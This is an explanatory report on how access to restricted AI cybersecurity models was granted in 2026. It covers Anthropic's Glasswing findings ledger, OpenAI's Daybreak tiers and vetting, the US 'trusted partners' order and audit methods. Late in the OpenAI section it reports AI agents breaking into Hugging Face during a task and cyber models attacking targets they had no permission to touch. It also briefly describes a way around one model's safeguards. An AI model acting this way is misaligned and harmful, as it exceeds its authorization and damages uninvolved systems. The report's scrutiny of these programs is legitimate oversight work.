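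Anthropic resolved some of these problems. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD flaw and the CVE number for a serious flaw in the publishing software Ghost, which Garrity had found missing in June. The updates also became more regular, arriving in early October and early November. But the gap between patches and fixed entries grew from 70 in May to 219 in August and 412 in November, when EconoTimes counted 217 fixed entries against 629 patches on the dashboard.

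A publication delay may explain part of this gap. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so that users have time to install it. If it marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the details, recent patches won't show up in the ledger yet. But the 421 patches on the August 26 dashboard were all more than 45 days old by November 2, when the ledger had only 217 fixed entries. Anthropic may have reclassified some of the other 204 as duplicates or extended the wait for them. Its page about the dashboard does not explain the difference.

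Garrity's criticism of the bulk updates matters for anyone relying on the ledger's dates. The ledger lists the day Anthropic revealed each finding, but Garrity found that this was not always the day the public could first see it. For example, the wolfSSL finding mentioned above has a reveal date of August 17, but the update was dated August 26. A nine-day gap makes little difference to a software user but could matter in a dispute about who found a flaw first. In 18 cases, the patch was older than Anthropic's report to the maintainer, which suggests that somebody else had found the flaw or that the maintainers had fixed it themselves.

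Garrity also questioned the high confirmation rate, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text. A stronger example came from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl. Of the five Mythos findings he examined, one was a security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. That is a poor result, but five findings from one project are limited evidence about thousands from hundreds of projects.

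### How serious the flaws are

Garrity's most important finding was that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. In a typical disagreement, Claude and the outside firm both rated the wolfSSL finding high, and the maintainers rated it low.

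Anthropic responds that maintainers often apply project-specific rules, which Claude can't access when it rates a flaw. Maintainers also know how people use their software, although they may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores behind each rating, so outsiders can't tell who is right in a given case.

The outside firms agree with Claude much more often. On November 2, Anthropic reported that the firms had given the same rating as Claude in 88 percent of 1,868 cases. They also rated 96 percent of the flaws that Claude had called high or critical as high or critical. In Anthropic's May update, the equivalent figure was 69 percent of the flaws confirmed as real.

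Claude may have become better at rating flaws, but the two samples also differ. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when deciding what to report, so a flaw that a firm downgraded to "low" was probably less likely to enter the ledger and count as a disagreement. An outsider who saw only the 88 percent figure would think independent experts had largely settled the question, when the people responsible for the software often disagree.

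### Schneier's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint in June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found "something fishy about the data", mainly because almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought the big problem was that Anthropic withheld the details and just said "trust us". In April, the same blog's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) had criticized the company for deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first, when people with no say in the decision would bear the risk.

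Anthropic withholds details to protect users who have not yet installed a fix. This is reasonable, especially since Mythos Preview can turn those details into a working attack. The number of patches in June was low, plausibly because many reports were only weeks old and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

But protecting users doesn't explain everything Anthropic leaves out. It could publish the scores behind its severity ratings for flaws that are already public, and the number of entries withdrawn for each reason, without helping attackers much. Schneier's objection is strongest for this kind of information, because Anthropic could replace trust with evidence at little risk.

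Outsiders should soon be able to check new findings earlier. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic plans to share details after 30 days for those of high or critical severity and after 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days. It also plans to shorten the usual wait between a patch and full technical details to 30 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions, so outsiders will still need to watch for missed deadlines.

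### Dates, omissions and partners' findings

When Anthropic publishes the full text of a finding, anyone can recompute its hash. If the hash matches one in a copy of the ledger that somebody saved in May, the text existed in May and Anthropic has not changed it since. This is solid evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's honesty, but outsiders can get it only if Anthropic publishes the text. They can't yet check the hash for a critical flaw in wolfSSL that let attackers forge security certificates. Anthropic has published a description of that flaw but not the exact text behind the hash, because the text refers to other flaws that are still secret (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026)).

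The commitment dates are much weaker evidence than the hashes. At launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the ledger could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date." By November, it had replaced this with a weaker claim that the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first published the hash. The date for the forged-certificate flaw is March 26, 57 days before the ledger existed. In this case, the maintainers are a better source on timing than the hash, because they received the report and released a patch on April 8.

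The ledger also can't show that Anthropic has included everything. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic decides which candidates to add. Anthropic publishes a hash of the data behind each dated version of the dashboard, so outsiders can check that the page matches the data but not that the data is complete. Maintainers could help by comparing the reports they received with the entries for their projects, but only once Anthropic reveals which entries those are. They would not learn about flaws that Anthropic found but never reported.

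The ledger's main limitation is that it covers only Anthropic's own searches of open-source software. Glasswing's partners mostly search their own products, and Anthropic has summarized their results in totals and a few examples, such as Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. In April, VulnCheck found 40 public CVE records that credited Anthropic's researchers but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Partners could publish hashes of their findings through Anthropic without being named. Outsiders could then check individual findings once the details became public, but they would still have to trust each partner to submit embarrassing findings.

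## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: access by application

Anthropic invited Glasswing's first participants. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, has been open to applicants since February 2026, although at first only at its lowest level. Because anyone can apply, some applicants are refused, and they know what they asked for and what answer they got. Outsiders can test, without seeing OpenAI's register, whether it treats similar applicants alike by comparing refused applicants' cases with successful ones.

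### From an identity check to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company started the program because its safeguards were hindering legitimate security work. Under the pilot, individuals could avoid some blocks by verifying their identity. Companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative, according to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*. More permissive models were available by invitation only.

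On April 14, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the program to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". It also added higher tiers, whose members could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze compiled software without its source code. The company promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It does not appear to have published how many people and teams it has admitted since.

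OpenAI released three more cyber models, in June, August and November (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). In August it also introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows how the tiers work now, according to OpenAI's program overview and its guide for organizations, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
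|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Advanced vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | Individuals, organizations, governments | Organizations | Red organizations, with separate approval |
| What approval adds | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI's newest cyber model |
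| Security conditions | For individuals: hardware security key, identity check | Single sign-on | By default, requests through the programming interface only from approved networks |

Red allows much more than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. The test included GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI first limited Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of the requests, while Sol completed 2 percent with Blue and 1.5 percent without it. A firm that simulates attacks for a living would therefore gain little from Blue, so any count of refusals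 should include applicants who asked for Red and got only Blue.

### Named participants and their clients

In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organizations that had joined the program by mid-April. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and the rest were technology and security companies. None was a power company, a water utility or a hospital. Such organizations may have joined without being named, so the list is weak evidence about the program's coverage.

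OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, that may use the models on behalf of their clients. The clients don't get direct access, so a hospital that benefits from the models by hiring one of these firms would not appear in OpenAI's register as a participant.

OpenAI has since tried to reach essential services directly. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other support (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In November it created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from the dollar figure how many water companies have access, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that number.

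### How OpenAI decides

An individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan and a hardware security key (a physical device that confirms a login) and pass an identity check. An organization fills in a form. The verification company Persona then checks the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible and suitable. Government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

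OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it doesn't explain how it weighs these factors. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the promise of objective criteria, and it probably favors large security vendors, whose products protect many customers. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

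### The participant addendum

Organizations must accept a participant addendum when they apply. In the version on OpenAI's form in August 2026, the applicant declares that everything it entered is true "in all respects" and promises to report material changes. The person who signs must have the authority to sign. False or outdated information counts as a material breach of contract.

The addendum allows only defensive and authorized security work. It bars unauthorized access, theft of credentials or data, destructive malware, denial-of-service attacks and help for sanctioned entities, among other things. Participants may analyze malware or plan simulated attacks, as long as they don't target live systems without permission. They may give access only to their own staff and may not share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent. Extra terms for governments rule out offensive operations,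 so a military could use the models to defend its own networks but not to attack another country's.

OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". A participant must immediately report suspected unauthorized use. It must also cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of its credentials, and the liability limits in its main contract don't apply. These terms give participants a strong reason to guard their logins, but may also discourage them from reporting a breach that could lead OpenAI to end their access.

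The addendum contains no clause on monitoring, audits or confidentiality. It is part of a broader services agreement, so any such terms would have to come from there. The addendum lets OpenAI demand more documents, which is the closest it comes to an audit right, but it gives no such power to a regulator or an independent examiner. OpenAI does list monitoring among its controls, and it generally requires Private Safety Processing when organizations use GPT-6 Cyber through its API with no data retained. In the current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that the information it collects from applicants will not prevent all misuse.

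### Refusals, reasons and appeals

OpenAI does not appear to publish the number of applications, the share it refuses or a breakdown of its reasons for refusal. It does notify individuals whose security key or subscription no longer qualifies. They can fix the problem and reapply, though approval is not guaranteed.

Applicants learn much less when OpenAI judges them ineligible. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, support staff cannot override the decision or "provide details about the checks behind the result". Applicants can retry verification if the website offers another attempt, and organizations can ask their account team to confirm their eligibility. The page describes no appeal to a second reviewer or anyone outside the company.

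OpenAI has made at least one mistake that affected individual participants. According to the same page, it corrected a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologized. Those users had to apply again for access under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining it. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what went wrong. Outsiders know about the error only because OpenAI had to tell the people it affected.

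### Comparing notes

Refused applicants can share what they know, as in the OpenAI community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. A security researcher reported passing Persona's identity check but then getting a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. It was unclear which applied. A coworker on the same team got access after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a software bug, perhaps triggered by an earlier, mistaken application through the route for organizations.

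Two cases can't confirm that theory, but they make it less likely that OpenAI objected to the employer. A larger pool of applicants could settle some questions without statistics. For example, OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and applicants from 50 countries could soon work out where it is unavailable.

Approval rates are harder to estimate, because the applicants who volunteer their results are not a random sample. Suppose 100 small firms and 100 large firms apply, and OpenAI approves 60 of each. Half of the refused small firms complain publicly, but only a tenth of the refused large firms do, and a tenth of the approved firms in each group announce their access. The public would see 6 approvals and 20 refusals for small firms (23 percent approved) and 6 approvals and 4 refusals for large ones (60 percent). OpenAI would appear to strongly favor large firms even though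 it had approved both groups at the same rate.

A trade association could avoid most of this problem by signing up firms before they apply and collecting every result. The addendum itself does not stop applicants from disclosing their results. The association should not publish successful applications in full, because impostors could copy them.

### Paired testing

Paired testing is a stronger method for detecting unequal treatment. Researchers send two applicants who match in every relevant respect except one, such as race, to the same decision-maker and compare the results. If the match is good, a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the trait they varied.

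Researchers have long used this method to study housing discrimination. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a 2012 national study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, in which Urban Institute researchers ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, one white tester and one Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age contacted the same housing provider about an advertised home. The two presented themselves as equally qualified and separately recorded what happened.

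Minority testers were about as likely as white testers to get an appointment and hear about at least one home. But agents told Black renters of about 11 percent fewer units than equally qualified white renters, and showed Black homebuyers about 18 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white homebuyers. A study that recorded only outright refusals would have missed most of this. A test of OpenAI's program should record the tier offered, the waiting time and any requests for more documents, as well as whether OpenAI approved the application.

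### An example with 40 pairs

Suppose a trade association recruits 40 pairs of real security firms that all want Red access. The firms in each pair do similar work, hold similar credentials and operate in the same country, but one is much larger than the other. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI approves both firms | 16 |
| OpenAI refuses both firms | 10 |
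| OpenAI approves only the larger firm | 12 |
| OpenAI approves only the smaller firm | 2 |

OpenAI has approved 28 of the 40 larger firms (70 percent) and 18 of the 40 smaller ones (45 percent). The association can check whether chance could explain the gap with a sign test, which uses only the 14 pairs in which one firm was approved and the other wasn't. If size made no difference, the approved firm in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be the smaller or the larger one.

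Fourteen coin tosses have 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, equally likely outcomes. Larger firms win all 14 tosses in 1 outcome, 13 tosses in 14 outcomes and 12 tosses in 91 outcomes, so they win at least 12 in 106 outcomes. The association would have been just as concerned about a bias toward smaller firms, so it also counts the 106 outcomes in which smaller firms win at least 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in 212 of the 16,384 outcomes, or about 1.3 percent of the time.

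A split of 10 to 4 would be much less convincing, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. With only five differing pairs, even a 5–0 split would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The association should also choose the trait and the number of pairs in advance. If it tested ten irrelevant traits at that level, it would have up to a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent bias.

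Even the 12–2 result would not prove that OpenAI broke its own rules, because the company openly considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem, and larger firms may do better on that. But OpenAI would have to explain how the result fits with its April promise to serve "legitimate actors large and small".

### Limits of testing from outside

Housing testers can invent an income or a family, but an invented security firm would have to pass a business check. Whoever signed its application would breach the addendum's promise of accurate information and could also break the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court found that researchers studying discrimination would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law by giving websites false information against their terms, but that ruling would not excuse forged identity documents.

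Housing testers also have legal support that AI applicants lack. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available housing could sue even if they had not intended to rent. Fair housing law gives people a right to truthful information about available homes, but no comparable right exists for restricted AI models.

Using real firms avoids false statements but makes matching much harder. A larger firm usually has more certified staff, a longer history and better internal security. Some of these differences are legitimate reasons to approve it, and outsiders may not see them all. Individuals may be easier to match, since two colleagues can share an employer, a job and a type of account. Only an auditor with access to the files could check what OpenAI knew about each applicant.

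If OpenAI tightened its rules between two applications, the later one would be less likely to succeed, whichever firm sent it. The association should therefore have both firms apply in the same week and choose at random which goes first. OpenAI might also notice the test and take extra care with those firms, because it sees every application, whereas a housing test is spread across thousands of separate landlords.

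Paired testing also can't show whether the misuse controls work. A program that approved every competent impostor, large or small, would pass a fairness test. Vetting doesn't remove every danger either, because a model can cause harm even when its user means well. Riley reported that AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI later tested whether its cyber models would attack easy targets that they had no permission to touch. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and refused applicants can't check the result by comparing their experiences.

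## The US government's selection of "trusted partners"

Since June 2026, the US government has also had a say in who gets early access to the most capable models. An organization that doesn't get access may not know whether the developer or the government excluded it, or whether anyone considered it. By contrast, an applicant that OpenAI refuses knows which company made the decision.

The government's role is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "trusted partners" twice without defining it.

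### The classified test and the voluntary framework

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, August 1, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of such models.

| Step | Who decides | Conditions in the order |
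|---|---|---|
| Design the test | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with other agencies | Classified |
| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Give the government early access | The developer | Up to 30 days, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property |
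| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The aim is secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure |

None of these steps comes with a duty to report anything to the public or to Congress.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also explains this timing. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the developer releases it more widely, so their head start could be two weeks or a year.

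The security rules in the table protect a model while the government has it. The order contains no similar rules for trusted partners, although the people who got into Mythos Preview in April did so through a private contractor. The framework may add such rules.

The order includes something close to a coverage goal. It tells CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Those tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". If CISA published how many rural hospitals had received such a model, anyone could judge its progress.

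Two other clauses limit what a rejected organization can do. One states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so officials can reply that there is no license for them to deny. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a utility suing over its exclusion would need to rely on some other law.

Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the first clause reflects a legal limit more than a concession, because the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute and courts would have blocked one. The administration wrote in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

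### Restrictions before the framework existed

The first restrictions came ten days after the order, under a different legal power. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

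Export control normally combines public rules with confidential licenses for individual buyers. In this case, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same.

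*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. Stamos's support makes Anthropic's account more credible, but the public had no written government case to compare it with. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wanted Congress to set up a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

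Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies, which it did not name.

Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. The more dangerous model came back first because its users were a small, selected group.

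OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. Its launch announcement said that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and others who needed them. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, since a model with 20 customers earns little. But it had also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, so its own safety policy did not require the limits.

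The restrictions were brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so the first customers had a 13-day head start. Google said later that month that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### Who chose the first 20 customers?

Public accounts of the selection differ. O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use Sol. OpenAI's announcement was milder, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving customers one at a time.

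The White House denied that it was approving releases. When OpenAI prepared its wider release in July, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided the timing and scope of their releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

These accounts may all describe the same process. OpenAI could have proposed customers and dropped any that officials objected to, without the government ever issuing a formal approval. But the accounts imply different answers about who is responsible. The list is a business decision if OpenAI chose the customers, but if officials chose them, the government was distributing a valuable benefit without published rules. US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the second view and complained of "No law. No process. No oversight."

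Think tanks on the right and the left concluded that the program was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it de facto involuntary licensing on the day of the GPT-5.6 release, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar argument in August. The timing supports them, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market and so had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. But OpenAI had expected a broad release within weeks and got one, so if this was licensing, it was fairly light in OpenAI's case.

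Outsiders cannot measure how much the government influenced the list. OpenAI might have proposed 20 companies and heard no objections, or proposed 60 and dropped 40 after the government objected. Either way, the public would have seen about 20 unnamed customers.

Joint selection could make the process easier to audit. OpenAI should have a record of the names it sent, and the government should have a record of its replies, whereas Anthropic alone kept the records of its early choices for Glasswing. An examiner who saw both sets of records could test whether they are complete by looking for names that appear in only one. The examiner would still miss organizations that OpenAI never proposed.

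### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

On August 4, officials discussed it with a larger group. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its discussions. Both reports can be true if only a few small companies attended, but outsiders don't know how the White House chose whom to invite.

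The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the test itself classified, though it has not spelled one out. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA. These arguments don't apply to the rules for choosing partners.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework is not classified. When asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The statement confirms the decision not to share the framework with everyone but doesn't explain it. Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether the White House was acting for national security reasons, did not want outside researchers and experts to weigh in, or had some other motive.

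Some of the contents reached the press anyway. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption, and Axios reported the logging requirement for government reviews. Both details concern how the government reviews models, so they are little help to a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner.

It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. When Axios asked in August, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The answer matters to US allies because Glasswing had participants in more than 15 countries and the June directive had barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

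Businesses were confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in the program as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

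### The lawsuit and the coalition letter

In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the framework, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Gold reported that the group was trying to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

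Under that act, anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A judge can read disputed records in private to check the government's reasons for withholding them. Because the framework is unclassified, the government would need some other exemption to withhold it in full. Partners' names would be harder to obtain, since the government could argue that they are confidential business information. The act doesn't cover OpenAI's own files, but it could cover any list that OpenAI sent to an agency.

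Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework publicly. The signatories to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included conservative and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and Common Cause. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it for confidentiality or national security, but said it had a duty to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

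The groups argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture the regulatory process, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules for frontier AI. These are good reasons to publish it, but the letter doesn't mention trusted partners. The groups were mainly concerned with how the government reviews models and whether it could keep them from the public. Even if Trump had agreed to all their requests, the public might have learned the selection standards but not how many partners there were or how many organizations the government had turned away.

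*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers about its AI framework on October 6. A week later, the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The administration does not appear to have published any selection criteria or totals.

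By late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a separate issue from who gets access to those models.

### Liu's proposal

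Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed two changes to the program on October 9, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu is concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu is also concerned that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether an organization is eligible.

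To address the first problem, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. Liu suggests four of these contractor-run centers, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would assess models, but government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the US government's program for authorizing cloud services. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

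The centers would be fairly independent of AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that each center must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that overruled the NSA could be contradicting its own sponsor.

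Auditors who depend on their clients' fees have a similar problem. A long-term relationship may help, because a center with a secure contract risks less by disagreeing than a firm that must win its next job. Publishing how often the assessors and the NSA disagreed would still be useful, and it would reveal nothing about the test.

Better assessment of models would not make the choice of partners fairer. An assessor might discover that the NSA had wrongly exempted a model, but would not notice if a well-connected company had received a covered model ahead of better candidates. The centers have the clearances and facilities to examine the list of partners too, but someone would have to assign them that job and give them the records.

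Under Liu's second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish "function-based" criteria for partners, meaning criteria that depend on what an organization does. The White House would have to change its attitude, since NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose AI testing unit has had to stop publishing its reviews.

### What published criteria would settle

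Suppose NIST published a rule that a water company qualifies if it serves at least 250,000 people, has security staff on call at all hours, and can install urgent fixes within three days.

A water company could then judge whether it was eligible and, if not, what it needed to change. Small companies would have the same information as the companies that attended the August meeting. Critics could object that many local utilities, which the order names as organizations to help, can't afford security staff at night. Researchers could use public data to count the companies that serve enough people, which would give an upper limit on the number that qualify. NIST could also settle the question about foreign governments in one sentence.

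The rule would explain much less about who gets access if places were scarce. If 1,000 organizations met NIST's criteria and a developer could take 20, 980 eligible organizations would miss out. The government would need a second rule to choose among them, such as ranking them by the number of people they serve or holding a lottery. Without one, officials could follow the published criteria and still give every place to their friends.

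Published criteria also wouldn't help an organization the government never considered. In June, OpenAI proposed the names, so a hospital that met every criterion but had no relationship with OpenAI might not have been on the list officials saw. In that case, the government would have no refusal to record. One remedy would be to let organizations apply directly to NIST or CISA, which would pass eligible names to every participating developer.

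The suspicion of political favoritism would remain too. O'Brien notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. This doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation. But a company that has publicly criticized the administration could reasonably worry that it won't be chosen as a trusted partner, and a list of criteria would not reassure it.

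Criteria also wouldn't tell the public whether the misuse controls worked, such as whether anyone had checked a partner's round-the-clock staffing.

The government could answer some of these questions by publishing, for each release, how many organizations developers proposed, how many officials objected to, and which criterion each of those failed. With only about 20 partners, a breakdown by sector might identify some of them, so the sectors would have to be broad.

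The government could also publish partners' names after a delay. After July 9, anyone could use GPT-5.6, so attackers had little reason to steal access from OpenAI's first 20 customers. Some customers may have needed a few more months to fix the flaws they had found, and some may have wanted privacy for commercial reasons. But the case for secrecy weakens quickly when a model soon becomes public. A rule requiring the government to name partners six months after general release would let outsiders check past selections with little risk to security.

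## Independent auditors: what an attestation can establish

Naming partners after six months would let outsiders check past selections. An independent auditor could check current ones, because the auditor can read the register without publishing it. Software companies already pay for this kind of check on their security, usually through a SOC 2 report, and the operator of a restricted-access program could use the same method.

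### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. A cloud provider typically buys a SOC 2 report to convince customers that their data is safe, so that it doesn't have to let every customer inspect its systems.

The provider's managers describe their system and sign a claim about it, such as that their controls meet the institute's security criteria. A control is a routine step that prevents or catches a problem, like having a manager approve each new account. An outside accounting firm, the examiner, then tests the claim by interviewing staff, reading records and repeating some of the steps itself. It signs an opinion on whether the claim is true "in all material respects", meaning apart from errors too small to matter to a reader. The opinion can be qualified (the claim is true except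 for a stated problem) or adverse (the claim is not true), and the examiner can decline to give one if it couldn't get enough evidence.

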